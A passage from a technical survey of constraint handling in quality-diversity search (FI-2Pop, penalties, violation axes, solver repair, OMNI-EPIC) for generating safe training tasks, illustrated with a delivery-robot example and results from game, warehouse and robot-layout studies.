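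C stays in the infeasible archive after D appears. Suppose a later mutation moves the crossing to a quieter road, producing a task with a hazard score of 0.30. The new task would replace C, because its violation is 0.10 and C's is 0.20. Over time, each infeasible cell comes to hold a task closer to the limit.

### Choosing infeasible parents by their offspring

Selection by violation favors infeasible parents that are likely to have feasible offspring, but not those likely to have good ones. Gallotta, Arulkumaran and Soros (2022), in *Surrogate Infeasible Fitness Acquirement FI-2Pop for Procedural Content Generation*, try to select for both. Their program records the quality of every feasible offspring that an infeasible parent produces, and the share of its offspring that are feasible. It then trains a small neural network, the surrogate, to predict

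$$\text{score}(x) = P(\text{an offspring of } x \text{ is feasible}) \times \text{quality of its feasible offspring}$$

where the second factor is the mean, maximum or minimum over the recorded offspring. A parent with a feasible offspring one time in ten and a mean quality of 0.8 among them would score 0.08. Until there are data to learn from, all infeasible candidates have the same small score.

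The experiments generated spaceships for the game *Space Engineers*. No two blocks of a ship could overlap, and every ship needed certain parts, such as a cockpit and thrusters. Over 20 runs of 50 generations, using the mean raised the average quality of the best ship from 2.89 to 2.97. The change made almost no difference inside Constrained MAP-Elites (2.584 against 2.585).

Quality there rose to 2.80 when the program also chose parents from the highest-scoring cells, but the share of the grid filled fell from 6.2% to 4.3%. No reported run combines this selection method with the ordinary infeasible score, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from the surrogate. Gallotta and colleagues also note that the surrogate needs many offspring to cross between the feasible and infeasible populations before it has enough data to learn from.

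For hazardous tasks, this variant has the advantage of needing only a yes-or-no judge. But the score doesn't directly favor less dangerous parents, so a very dangerous task would still often be chosen as a parent if simple edits turned it into instructive permitted tasks.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

A recent test was unfavorable to FI-2Pop. *A Markovian Framing of WaveFunctionCollapse for Procedurally Generating Aesthetically Complex Environments* (Yiu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested ways to generate game maps from tiles that may sit next to only certain other tiles. Each map also had to contain a path of an exact length, and longer paths were harder. The paper compared FI-2Pop with a search that subtracts rule violations from quality, and with two versions of a search whose generator rules out tiles that do not fit. The table gives the share of runs that found a perfect map.

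| Path length | FI-2Pop | Penalty | Generator that enforces the tile rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96% | 85% | 100% |
| 40 | 84% | 95% | 98–100% |
| 50 | 49% | 65% | 95–97% |
| 60 | 8% | 16% | 72–84% |

When FI-2Pop did succeed at length 50, it took about 30 generations on average, compared with 70 for the penalty method. On maps that also had to contain a river, FI-2Pop succeeded in at most 4% of runs at any length, and the penalty method in at most 14%. Yiu and colleagues note that they used only 48 candidates in total, which may have hurt FI-2Pop in particular because it splits them between two populations. Even so, these results are evidence against assuming that separate breeding will beat simpler methods when the rules are strict.

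Researchers in multi-objective optimization, where a search balances several goals at once, have extended this idea by adding populations for each constraint. *Decoupling Constraints from Two Directions for Evolutionary Constrained Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) describes a method with an archive of infeasible candidates and one additional population per constraint. *Ranking Constraints via Topological Dual-Directional Search in Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) describes a method that adds two populations per constraint, one of which explores the infeasible side. The method minimizes total violation to keep these candidates close to the boundary. A task generator could similarly keep separate populations for traffic hazards and for collisions with people, so that each could receive its own repairs.

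### What the feasible archive guarantees

All these methods use infeasible candidates to guide the search, but none relaxes the rule for entering the feasible side. *Preference-Based Constraint Handling for Multi-Objective Design-Decision Optimisation* (2026) makes this explicit for engineering design, where a graded score helps the search approach feasibility but a design is admissible only if it satisfies every hard constraint. As with an archive built by rejection, every member of the feasible archive is therefore guaranteed to have passed the stated test, but that test may have omitted a danger or given a wrong result.

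*Intentional Computational Level Design* (Khalifa, Green and colleagues, 2019) used FI-2Pop to generate short *Super Mario Bros.* scenes that require a particular skill, but its tests misjudged some scenes. A scene counted as requiring running if a strong game-playing program could finish it and a copy that could not run failed. One scene passed because the copy walked forward at once and died when a flying enemy landed on it, but a player who waits a moment can finish that scene without running. In another experiment, scenes that were supposed to require collecting a mushroom kept passing in one generation and failing in a later one. As a partial remedy, the researchers tested scenes repeatedly and kept the lowest result. A task generator could likewise have its stored tasks judged again and keep each task's highest hazard score.

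Two-population methods probably make such errors more common, because selecting for smaller violations produces many tasks close to the limit. Suppose a judge wrongly passes one in 20 of the tasks that are slightly too dangerous, and its errors are independent. If the infeasible population produces 60 such tasks, the chance that the judge passes at least one is $1 - 0.95^{60}$, or about 95%. A task that passes competes on quality alone, and it can stay in the feasible archive, where the learner trains on it, until a better task replaces it or someone tests it again.

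## The third view: penalize or map the size of the violation

Two-population methods sort candidates by whether they comply and treat the two groups differently. A search can instead keep all candidates in one archive and treat hazard as a matter of degree. A delivery task that brings the robot slightly too close to a pedestrian is less dangerous than one that sends it into fast traffic, and rejecting both loses that difference. Engineers can also use the size of a violation to judge what they would gain by relaxing a requirement a little.

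A program can use the size of the violation by subtracting it from quality or by making it one of the features that define the cells. Both methods need a judge that can rate how hazardous a task is, not only check whether it is over the limit.

### Subtracting a penalty

A search with penalties runs the ordinary MAP-Elites loop but compares candidates on an adjusted score:

$$F(x) = \text{quality}(x) - w\cdot\max\{0,\ \text{hazard}(x) - 0.20\}$$

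The weight $w$ sets how much quality a task loses per unit of excess over the hazard limit. With $w = 3$, a task that exceeds the limit by 0.10 loses 0.30 of quality. Permitted tasks lose nothing, so the penalty doesn't change how they compete with one another. The method is easy to add and can work well. In the tile-map experiments of Yiu and colleagues, a search with penalties found perfect maps with long paths more often than FI-2Pop did.

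The four delivery tasks score as follows.

| Task | Quality | Violation | Score with $w=1$ | Score with $w=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: station hall | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B: station hall with a tight deadline | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| C: road crossing through traffic | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| D: C with a signal | 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

With $w = 1$, B scores 0.75 and displaces A from cell 1, even though B is forbidden and A is not. With $w = 3$, B scores 0.45 and A keeps its place. In general, a forbidden task with quality $q_f$ and violation $v$ scores below a permitted one with quality $q_p$ only if

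$$w > \frac{q_f - q_p}{v}.$$

For A and B the threshold is $0.30/0.15 = 2$. No fixed weight is high enough for every pair of tasks, because the violation $v$ can be very small. If B broke the limit by only 0.01, the weight would have to exceed 30. Whoever set the limit at 0.20 presumably wanted to exclude a task at 0.21, even if it is hardly more dangerous than a permitted one.

A fixed penalty solves this problem. Suppose the program subtracts an extra 1 from the score of every task over the limit. Quality never exceeds 1 in this example, so every forbidden task scores below zero and loses to any permitted task in its cell.

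Without a fixed penalty, a weight that works at the start of training may fail later. When quality measures how much the robot can still learn from a task, A's quality falls as the robot masters it. If the program scores A again after its quality has fallen to 0.40, a task like B can take over the cell with its score of 0.45.

*Quality Diversity for Reliable Data Driven Time-Use Optimization* (Neumann, Dumuid and colleagues, 2026) used a penalty of this kind in MAP-Elites, but applied it to uncertainty instead of hazard. The program searched for good ways for children to divide a 24-hour day among activities such as sleep, school and exercise. It predicted an outcome for each schedule and subtracted 6.36 times the uncertainty of the prediction. With seven kinds of activity, the best schedule for school performance had a predicted score of 572, compared with 580 without the penalty, and its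 uncertainty fell from 73 to 65. With only four kinds of activity, the maps hardly changed. The penalty moved the archive toward more reliable schedules with little loss in predicted score, as intended, but it put no upper limit on the uncertainty of a stored schedule.

### The empty-cell problem

No penalty weight can keep a forbidden task out of an empty cell. With $w = 3$, task C scores −0.10, worse than any permitted task could, but if cell 2 is empty when C arrives, MAP-Elites stores it because there is no elite to compare it with. With a weight of 1,000, C would score −199.5 and still be stored. The program of Neumann and colleagues also stores a schedule if the cell is empty or if the schedule's penalized score beats the occupant's.

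The penalty helps once a permitted task lands in the cell. With $w = 3$, D would replace C even with a quality of only 0.05, whereas plain MAP-Elites would keep C unless D's quality was above 0.50. Until D arrives, however, the learner can train on C. If every task that lands in a cell is hazardous, the cell will hold a hazardous task for the whole run. The penalty therefore helps least in the parts of the grid where hazardous tasks are most common.

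In some algorithms, a heavily penalized candidate can even steer the search. CMA-ME, a variant of MAP-Elites for candidates described by numbers, learns which directions of change have improved the archive. *Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2022) explains that CMA-ME ranks every candidate that opens a new cell above every candidate that improves a filled one. C would therefore outrank a permitted task that raised the best quality in cell 1 from 0.60 to 0.90, and the search would shift toward tasks like C.

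### Admission floors and rejection rules

To keep C out, the program needs a test that works when the cell is empty. One such test is an admission floor, a minimum score for entering any cell. Fontaine and Nikolaidis include one in CMA-MAE, their successor to CMA-ME. Each cell starts with an acceptance threshold equal to a minimum quality that the user chooses, and the program stores a candidate only if its score is above the threshold. Fontaine and Nikolaidis also prove, under some technical assumptions, that CMA-ME is the special case of CMA-MAE in which thresholds rise at the fastest rate and the minimum is an arbitrarily large negative number, so CMA-ME has no effective floor.

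With $w = 3$ and a floor of zero, C stays out of cell 2, but a task with the same violation and a quality of 0.90 would score 0.30 and enter the cell. Only a penalty that puts every forbidden task below the floor, as the fixed charge does, excludes them all. The penalty and the floor together then admit the same tasks as a rule that rejects everything over the limit (leaving aside permitted tasks of zero quality).

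CMA-MAE's thresholds also rise slowly, which can let a worse task replace a better one. After storing a candidate with score $f$, the program changes the cell's threshold $t$ to

$$(1-\alpha)\,t + \alpha f,$$

and Fontaine and Nikolaidis set $\alpha$ to 0.01 in their main experiments. If A enters cell 1 with a score of 0.60, the threshold rises from 0 to just 0.006. With $w = 3$ and no fixed charge, B's 0.45 is well above that, so B replaces A despite its lower score. The slow rise is deliberate, because it keeps the search working on a promising region for longer. For their comparisons, the researchers kept a separate record of the best solution in each cell. A task generator built on CMA-MAE should do the same and let the learner train only from that record.

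*Source code for sage.data.noise.cma_mae_mining*, sage-gw's documentation for a program that searches through detector noise, advises keeping the floor below typical scores so that the search can enter new cells. But a floor meant to exclude hazards must be high enough to block some of those entries.

A separate rejection rule is simpler. Brevault and Balesdent (2023) used one in *Bayesian Quality-Diversity approaches for constrained optimization problems* to design an aircraft wing and a small two-stage rocket. The version of MAP-Elites they used rejects infeasible designs before it applies the empty-cell rule.

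Their method still makes use of the size of violations. Exact simulations took minutes each, so the program first screened designs with statistical estimates of the constraints. For each constraint it computed the expected violation,

$$EV = \hat g\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\hat g}{s}\right) + s\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\hat g}{s}\right)$$

where $\hat g$ is the predicted value of the constraint, $s$ is the standard deviation of the prediction, and $\Phi$ and $\phi$ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal distribution. Suppose a task has a predicted hazard of 0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.10. The prediction is 0.05 under the limit, but the task might really be over it, and the expected violation is about 0.02. The program dropped designs whose expected violation was above a chosen tolerance. It then ran exact simulations on a selection of the rest, and only designs that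 met the exact constraints could enter the final archive. The graded score saved computing time without weakening the rule for admission.

### Penalties in a study of robot workspaces

*Environment Design for Reliable Shared Autonomy with Probabilistic Guarantees* (Tung, Gupta and colleagues, July 2026) shows how easily a penalty can be mistaken for a guarantee. In the shared autonomy it studies, a person steers a robot arm with a joystick, and the robot helps once it has inferred which object the person wants. The paper uses CMA-ME to arrange the objects on a table so that the robot can make this inference early.

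The quality of a layout was its worst-case margin, which measures how well the robot could distinguish the two most easily confused objects after an allowance for joystick noise. Under the paper's assumptions, a positive margin means that the robot identifies the right object at least 95% of the time. The descriptor was the average distance between objects and how far their center lay from the center of the workspace, on a grid of 20 by 20 cells. Every layout was supposed to meet three constraints:

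- All objects lie within an area of 55 by 90 centimeters.
- Any two objects are at least 12 centimeters apart.
- Every object is at least 15 centimeters from the starting position of the robot's hand.

According to the main text, these constraints ensure that the stored layouts are physically realizable and safe to carry out. The appendix describes a weaker measure, in which the program adds penalties to the objective, "discouraging infeasible layouts from entering the archive". The paper does not give the weight of the penalties, and it mentions neither an admission floor nor a check of the finished archives. Since CMA-ME accepts any candidate into an empty cell, an infeasible layout could enter the archive if the program worked as described. It would stay there unless a layout with a higher penalized score later reached the same cell.

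The published results don't show whether this happened. The archives ended up between 93.5% and 100% full, but a filled cell may hold an infeasible layout. The layouts illustrated in the paper satisfy the constraints, but they are the best ones found for each scene, and a penalty is most likely to have worked on those. Layouts in the other cells may not satisfy the constraints, which matters because Tung and colleagues call the hundreds of stored layouts feasible and suggest that users choose among them.

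The best layouts made the robot's job easier. The researchers simulated six scenes with two to eight objects to choose from and compared the best layout for each scene with 30 random ones. In five scenes, the robot's final guess was always right with the optimized layout and right 88% to 100% of the time with random layouts. The result for the eight-object scene is unclear because accuracy rose from 25% to 54% according to the paper's table, but from 67% to 97% according to its text. The margin in that scene was negative, so the 95% guarantee did not apply.

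An infeasible layout would probably do little harm here, since a person setting the table would notice that two objects were too close together. If a learner drew its tasks automatically, there would be no such check.

### Violations as axes of the map

Fioravanzo and Iacca avoid choosing a penalty weight by making each constraint an axis of the MAP-Elites grid, with candidates placed along it by the size of their violation. Each axis has five bins: no violation, up to 0.0001, up to 0.01, up to 1, and above 1. Candidates in different bins occupy different cells, so they never compete. The finished grid shows the best result found for each combination of violation levels, so a designer can see how much tolerating a given violation would improve the result.

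Fioravanzo and Iacca tested the method on 18 standard benchmark problems with up to four constraints each, using a 10-variable and a 30-variable version of each problem. They tried three ways of altering parents and made 25 runs for each combination. Each run evaluated 200,000 candidates on the 10-variable versions and 600,000 on the 30-variable versions.

Every run found at least one feasible solution on five problems, and no run did on seven. On one of the other six, 80% to 92% of runs found a feasible solution with 10 variables, and all runs did with 30. On the remaining five, the share ranged from 0% to 64%. The best specialized algorithm found a feasible solution in every run, except on the 30-variable version of one problem.

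The method's main weakness was equality constraints. All five problems that it always solved had only inequalities, while six of the seven that it never solved had at least one equality constraint. The seventh had only inequalities, but its feasible region had almost no volume. A condition such as $x + y = 1$ holds only along a line, which random changes nearly always miss. This weakness matters less for hazard limits, which are inequalities that most simple tasks satisfy.

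Fioravanzo and Iacca suspect that a second cause matters more, namely that the search spends too much time among infeasible candidates. One problem has two inequalities and two equations, which makes $5^4 = 625$ cells. Only four count as feasible, even with the small tolerance allowed for equations. The program picks parents evenly from the filled cells, so if the whole grid filled up, fewer than one parent in 100 would be feasible. At most 16% of runs on this problem found a feasible solution.

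As a remedy, they suggest a tolerance that shrinks during the run. *RDEx-CSOP* (2026) describes an optimizer that does this, basing its tolerance on the violations of its current best candidates. With 100 candidates, the tolerance starts at the 80th smallest violation, falls to the 20th smallest halfway through, and is zero for the last fifth of the run. A learner that trained on the archive throughout could therefore meet tolerated hazardous tasks during the first four-fifths.

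In the original design, the violations are the only axes. With a single hazard limit, all permitted tasks would compete for one cell, and the learner would get one task. A task generator would therefore need to keep its ordinary descriptor and add hazard as an axis. The delivery tasks would be stored like this, with their quality in brackets.

| Excess over the hazard limit | Cell 1 | Cell 2 |
|---|---|---|
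| None | A (0.60) | D (0.55) |
| Up to 0.10 | empty | empty |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | B (0.90) | C (0.50) |

All four tasks are kept, and B can no longer displace A. The map also shows where the limit reduces quality. In cell 1, the best forbidden task scores 0.30 higher than the best permitted one, while in cell 2 the limit causes no loss. Someone could use this to decide where to write better permitted tasks by hand, or to argue for raising the limit.

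The learner must draw only from the top row, which gives it the same protection as rejection, and C can still serve as a parent for D. Unlike in FI-MAP-Elites, the forbidden tasks compete on quality, so the lower rows gradually fill with the most instructive hazardous tasks the search can find. An archive like this would need protection from misuse, especially if the tasks were dangerous in themselves.

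### Closed cells

If some parts of the grid are known to be dangerous, closing them may seem enough. The program would discard any candidate whose descriptor falls in a closed cell, even if the cell is empty. This would require no hazard score, because the program already measures the descriptor.

Closing cells can exclude every hazardous task and keep every safe one only if the descriptor never places both kinds in the same cell. In the delivery grid, A and B share cell 1, so closing it would lose A and leaving it open would admit B. Cell 2 has the same problem with C and D.

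The layouts of Tung and colleagues show how a descriptor can lose this ability as candidates become more complicated. With two objects on the table, the average distance between objects is the distance between those two. Closing every cell below 12 centimeters would enforce the spacing rule exactly if a cell boundary fell at 12. Eight objects form 28 pairs. Suppose 27 pairs are 40 centimeters apart on average and the last pair is 5 centimeters apart, which breaks the rule. The overall average is 38.75 centimeters. Moving the last pair to a permitted 12 centimeters raises the average to 39, so the good and bad layouts would usually share a cell.

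Adding an axis for spare time before the deadline would separate A from B, and adding one for unprotected road crossings would separate C from D. But someone has to anticipate each danger, and every new axis multiplies the number of cells. The hazard score itself could serve as an axis, with a boundary exactly at 0.20. Closing every cell above that boundary would separate the tasks correctly whenever the judge was right, but this would be equivalent to the rejection rule and would depend on the judge just as much.

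Tasks written by a language model are probably the hardest case, because a few measured features capture so little of what a text can describe. For example, a harmless task and its risky version from *PlanGuard* would fall in the same cell unless an axis measured the one detail that differs between them.

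## The fourth view: stop the generator from producing forbidden tasks

Rejection, separate breeding and penalties all depend on a judge that recognizes a hazardous task after the generator has made it. The fourth approach limits what the generator can make. If the generator cannot describe a road crossing that lacks a signal, task C never exists, so nobody has to detect it or keep it from the learner. This matters most when the text of a task would itself be dangerous. POET's first obstacle courses had this protection by accident, because a few capped numbers described each course.

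A designer can restrict the language that describes tasks, have a solver build tasks that satisfy stated rules, or repair each candidate before the search stores it. Repair is a weaker form of prevention because the forbidden version briefly exists, but most of the experiments below use it.

### Restricted task languages

Samvelyan's thesis also presents MiniHack, a toolkit for building tasks from the dungeon game NetHack. Users write levels in a small special-purpose language with commands for mazes, corridors, terrain and monsters. One sample program picks lava, water or ice at random, draws two rivers of it, adds two monsters and turns 5% of the floor into trees. Nobody can use these commands to write a task about forging a signature, but the language does include lava and monsters, so it excludes only the dangers its designers left out.

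A restricted representation can also enforce a numerical rule. Tung and colleagues described each table layout by the position and angle of every object. Their search could not add a new object, such as a knife, but it could place an object within 15 centimeters of the robot's hand, which their rules forbade. If the program had instead described each object by its direction and distance from the hand, and had allowed only distances of 15 centimeters or more, no layout could have broken that rule, even one that filled an empty cell. The minimum gap between objects would be harder to build into the representation, because it depends on every pair of objects at once.

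For the delivery robot, a designer could provide a command for a crossing with a signal but none for a crossing without one, so the generator could produce D but not C. To exclude B, the designer could define the deadline as the time the robot needs at a safe speed plus some spare minutes, and forbid negative values for the spare minutes. This would fail if the designer calculated the time for an empty hall, because another command could fill the hall with people. Two commands that are harmless separately would then recreate B.

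### Solvers and repair operators

Constraint solvers can handle rules about combinations. A solver takes rules written as formulas and returns a solution that satisfies all of them, if one exists. Let $r = 1$ if a route crosses a road and $s = 1$ if there is a signal, and let each be 0 otherwise. The rule $r \le s$ allows a road with a signal, a signal with no road, or neither. It excludes only a road without a signal, which is task C.

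Sfikas, Liapis and Yannakakis point out in *A General-Purpose Expressive Algorithm for Room-based Environments* that solver-based generators produce one solution per run, with no intuitive way to guarantee that different runs give different results. They use a QD search to produce variety and add repair operators, small routines that each fix one kind of fault.

In their example, a mutation deletes one room from a floor plan and cuts another in two. The operators put the missing room back next to a neighbor, delete the stray piece of the divided room, enlarge both rooms to the right size, and replace a misplaced door. These repairs make a feasible plan more likely but do not guarantee one, so the program still needs FI-MAP-Elites to handle the failures. If the constraint were a hazard limit, the program would also still need a judge.

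A solver can make repair exact. In *Video Game Level Repair via Mixed Integer Linear Programming*, Zhang, Fontaine and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network on 50 human-made levels of a *Zelda* game and repaired its output. A mixed-integer linear program is a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers, together with a linear function to minimize. The rules required exactly one player, one key and one door, with a clear path from the player to the other two. The penalty was 1 for moving an object by one tile and 10 for deleting it, so the solver changed each level as little as the rules allowed. Of 1,000 generated levels, 24.3% were playable before repair and all were playable afterwards. Each repair took 0.13 seconds on average.

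An alternative to repair is to use validity as the search's quality score. Nikolaidis (2024), in *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization*, gives two reasons for preferring repair. A score used for validity cannot also measure something else, such as how well a robot performs. The search also tends to generate many invalid candidates.

### Repairing warehouse layouts

Zhang, Fontaine and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Robot Coordination and Layout Design for Automated Warehousing*, combined exact repair with MAP-Elites. (Yulun Zhang led this study, and Hejia Zhang led the one on game levels.) They wanted layouts in which up to 200 robots could carry goods without blocking one another. A layout is a grid of tiles, including shelves, empty floor, workstations for human staff, and endpoints, where robots stop to use a shelf. Robots cannot drive through shelves. A layout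 is valid if it meets three conditions:

- Robots can travel between any two places where they may need to stop.
- Every endpoint is next to at least one shelf.
- Every shelf is next to at least two endpoints.

The repaired layout must also contain a fixed number of shelves, $N_s$, and leave the area around the storage zone unchanged. To write this as a program, let $x_v$ equal 1 if tile $v$ has type $x$ after repair, and let $x_v^0$ be its value before. The solver minimizes

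$$\sum_{v}\sum_{x}|x_v - x_v^0|,$$

which amounts to changing as few tiles as possible. With $s_v$ for shelves and $e_v$ for endpoints, the rules on shelves and endpoints become

$$\sum_v s_v = N_s,\qquad \sum_{u \text{ next to } v} s_u \ge e_v,\qquad \frac{1}{2}\sum_{u \text{ next to } v} e_u \ge s_v.$$

If tile $v$ is a shelf, the right side of the last inequality is 1, so at least two neighbors must be endpoints. To enforce the travel rule, the solver must send an imaginary flow from one starting tile to every non-shelf tile, and no flow may leave a shelf. If such a flow exists, robots can reach all of those tiles.

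The descriptor is the number of separate groups of shelves and the average length of a robot's trip. Quality is throughput, the number of deliveries or other stops that the robots complete per time step. The search begins with random layouts, which it also repairs, and then repeats these steps:

1. Pick 50 layouts at random from the archive and change a few random tiles in each, two on average.
2. Repair the changed layouts.
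3. Simulate the robots in each repaired layout five times.
4. Measure quality and descriptor, and store the layout if it beats the elite in its cell.

Repairing one layout took up to two minutes, and simulating it took up to ten. A second version of the method therefore trained a neural network to predict the repaired layout and its throughput, and sent only promising layouts to the real solver and simulator.

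The table gives the throughput of the best layout under one of the two path-planning programs the researchers tested. "Congested" means that in every test run, more than half the robots were waiting at the same time.

| Warehouse | Robots | Human design | MAP-Elites | MAP-Elites with predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, trips between shelves | 88 | congested | 5.33 | 6.34 |
| Small, trips to workstations | 60 | congested | 4.08 | 4.28 |
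| Medium, trips to workstations | 90 | congested | 5.80 | 5.91 |
| Large, trips to workstations | 200 | congested | 6.27 | 6.30 |

The second row covers only the runs that escaped congestion, which were 80% of runs for plain MAP-Elites and 30% for the version with the predictor. In the large warehouse, the optimized layout could handle more than 300 robots, compared with fewer than 150 for the human design. The predictor also increased variety there, with 1,317 layouts in the archive compared with 1,039 without it.

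These results show that a QD search can enforce strict rules on every stored candidate and still find good, varied solutions. The paper does not compare repairing invalid layouts with rejecting them, so it is unclear how much repair contributed.

Repair becomes expensive as layouts grow. Zhang, Fontaine and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrarily Scalable Environment Generators via Neural Cellular Automata*, report that one repair of a layout with about 10,000 tiles could take eight hours. They therefore searched for small neural networks that generate layouts. The program trained these generators on small warehouses, repairing each layout, and then needed only one repair for each large warehouse. They also rewarded generators whose layouts needed little repair, using the score

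$$f_{\mathrm{opt}} = \text{throughput} + \alpha\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is, for warehouses, the share of tiles that the solver left unchanged.

This reward comes closest to training a generator to obey the rules by itself, and it had mixed results. In a large warehouse with evenly used workstations, 90% of simulations avoided congestion with $\alpha = 5$, and none did with $\alpha = 0$ or $\alpha = 1$. Repair took 20 seconds with $\alpha = 5$, compared with more than two and a half hours with $\alpha = 1$. But when robots used the workstations on one side more often, the generator trained with $\alpha = 5$ needed more repair than the one trained with $\alpha = 1$, and its repair took over four hours.

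In a factory version of the problem, the best generator produced no workstations and left the solver to place them. A task generator might similarly keep proposing forbidden tasks and rely on repair to make them safe, so any gap in the repair rules would matter more. *QD-MAPPER* (2024) uses the same kind of repair to ensure that maps for testing path-finding programs are connected and have the correct number of obstacles.

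### How repair changes the archive

Repair can change a candidate's descriptor, so the program has to repair the candidate before choosing its cell. *On the Importance of Environments in Human-Robot Coordination* (Fontaine, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) did this with kitchens for the cooking game *Overcooked*, where a robot and a simulated person make soup together. The program repaired each kitchen, simulated the pair working in it, and chose the cell based on how they divided the work. For each kitchen, the archive stored the numbers from which a neural network had generated the unrepaired version. Those numbers might describe an invalid kitchen, so a learner using such an archive would need each task to be repaired before receiving it.

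Suppose a mutation of A produces C, the road crossing through traffic. If the solver can add a signal, the smallest repair turns C into D, which goes into cell 2. With the invented mutation rate of one in 50 for adding a road, this takes about 50 offspring of A, compared with about 300 steps to reach D with FI-MAP-Elites and about 2,500 with rejection. But if the task language has no signals, the solver has to remove the road and shorten the route. The repaired task then lands in cell 1, where it competes with A, and cell 2 stays empty even though the search had produced a candidate for it.

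Repair can also make different candidates identical. In the *Zelda* study, Zhang and colleagues describe two levels that were each missing a piece of the outer wall, in different places. After the solver filled the gaps, the levels were the same. In a warehouse, the smallest repair may sometimes be to undo the mutation, so that step produces nothing new.

Repair reduced the variety of what the generator had proposed, but it kept far more than rejection would have. Of the 1,000 *Zelda* levels, 14.9% were duplicates after repair, which left 851 different playable levels. Discarding the unplayable ones would have left only 129.

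A solver that makes the smallest possible change also leaves a task close to the forbidden one it came from. This does no harm when a path is simply blocked or open, but with a hazard score the solver would tend to produce tasks just under the limit. A designer might therefore want to set the solver's limit lower than 0.20.

### Tasks written as program code

A solver can repair a warehouse because the warehouse is a list of tiles, each with a few possible values. In *OMNI-EPIC*, Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024) dropped that kind of restriction and had language models write each task as a Python program, including the simulated world, the rewards and the test for success. Their long-term aim is a system that can generate any possible learning environment. They used a single physics simulator in their experiments, but suggest letting later versions install other simulators or write new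 ones.

OMNI-EPIC's archive has no grid and no size limit. It starts with three tasks, which are crossing a bridge with gaps, climbing stairs and kicking a ball into a goal. The system then works as follows:

1. A language model reads up to ten related tasks from the archive, five that the robot learned and five that it failed, and describes a new task in words.
2. A language model turns the description into code, with up to five attempts to correct errors.
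3. Another model compares the new task with the ten most similar ones in the archive and discards it if it is not interesting.
4. The robot trains on the task, starting from what it learned on the most similar task it has solved.
5. A function in the generated code checks whether the robot succeeded. If it failed, a model revises the task and the robot tries again. The archive keeps tasks that the robot never learns, marked as failures.

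The filter in step 3 is a "model of interestingness", an idea from *OMNI* (2023). A language model trained on human writing has presumably absorbed some sense of what people find worthwhile, which is hard to define in a formula. The model is prompted to accept a task if it is new, surprising, fun to watch, suitably difficult or useful to people, and any one of these is enough.

In a run without training, OMNI-EPIC generated 200 tasks and soon went beyond its starting examples to tasks with moving platforms, levers and object delivery. Removing either the archive or the model of interestingness made the tasks less diverse. In one of five shorter runs with training, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed 6. The success checks were less dependable. When 50 people watched videos of the robot, their verdicts agreed with the checks 72.7% of the time. Models from 2024 wrote those checks, and current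 models would probably write better ones.

Faldor and colleagues say little about safety. Their introduction mentions that open-ended systems carry risks of their own, and their prompt for step 1 instructs the model to "ensure that the designs pose no harm to humans" and to respect human values. But the filter's criteria do not mention harm, and they do not test whether the model followed the instruction. DéjàQ and FATE, both from 2026, also filter mainly for usefulness.

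In one of OMNI-EPIC's published tasks, the success check omits a safety requirement stated in the description. The robot has to clear debris from a construction site while avoiding a moving bulldozer and excavator. It earns 10 points for each item it places in the right bin and loses 1 point for each time step it touches a vehicle. The success check tests only whether all the debris is in the bins and the robot is back at its starting place, so a robot that drove into the bulldozer on the way would still pass. A system that judged tasks by their descriptions alone would miss this problem. No robot trained on this task, which came from the run without training.

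Free-form code is also much harder to constrain than a grid of tiles. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every program whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Running a task before training would reveal only the dangers that arise in the test run.

### What formal rules leave out

A solver enforces only rules written as formulas. The warehouse constraints don't cover the safety of the staff at the workstations. A designer could add a minimum distance between busy aisles and people, but nobody has a formula for whether a task teaches a robot to deceive its users.

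As with FATE, a repair that brings objects within reach could also make an accident possible. Nikolaidis describes a kitchen robot that picks up a pot of boiling water and drops it, which could not happen if the pot were out of reach.

Someone could try to put the judge into the solver by requiring a hazard score of at most 0.20. The solver would look for the smallest edit that brings the score within the limit. That edit might remove the danger, or it might only change a detail in a way that misleads the judge.

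A narrow language also limits what an open-ended search can discover. The storage area of the large warehouse has 1,056 tiles of three possible types, which allows about $10^{504}$ layouts before any rules apply. All of them are warehouses, so the search could never produce a task about cooking or conversation. This doesn't matter to a company that wants a better warehouse, but it rules out most of the tasks that researchers would want for a learner with general abilities.

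A compromise is to start with a small language and add commands over time, with a person approving each one. A language model could still write the tasks, but only with approved commands. Approving commands would become harder as the language grew, because a new command may be dangerous only in combination with an old one. The person who reviews the 101st command has 100 new pairs to consider, and many more combinations of three or more.

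## Must the search produce forbidden candidates to find good permitted ones?

In the delivery example, discarding task C raised the expected time to reach D from about 300 steps to about 2,500. Those figures came from invented mutation rates, and a real search may slow down much more or much less. The most directly relevant experiment used game maps. Liapis and colleagues compared a method that discards infeasible candidates with methods that breed them, giving each method the same budget.

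### A comparison on game maps

The maps were square grids of passable and impassable tiles, and a map was again feasible if paths connected all its bases and resources. Four methods competed:

- plain novelty search, which ignores feasibility
- minimal criteria novelty search, the discarding method, which gives infeasible maps a score of zero
- FINS, which breeds infeasible maps separately and favors those closest to feasibility
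- FI2NS, which also breeds them separately but favors those least like earlier infeasible maps

Each method ran 50 times on each of three map sizes, with 100 maps per generation for 100 generations. Feasible maps were much rarer at the larger sizes. Of a million random maps, about 30,000 were feasible on the small grid (8 by 8 tiles), 852 on the medium (12 by 12) and 10 on the large (16 by 16).

Liapis and colleagues also varied how the program made new maps. With recombination, it joined parts of two parents and mutated the result 1% of the time. With mutation alone, it copied one parent and altered 5% to 20% of the tiles. The table gives the number of runs that found a feasible map, followed by the diversity of the feasible maps at the end, measured as the average share of tiles on which two maps differ.

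| Maps | Discarding | FINS | FI2NS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, recombination | 50 runs, 0.402 | 50 runs, 0.467 | 50 runs, 0.523 |
| Medium, recombination | 43 runs, 0.299 | 50 runs, 0.418 | 50 runs, 0.481 |
| Large, recombination | 7 runs, 0.176 | 50 runs, 0.361 | 30 runs, 0.293 |
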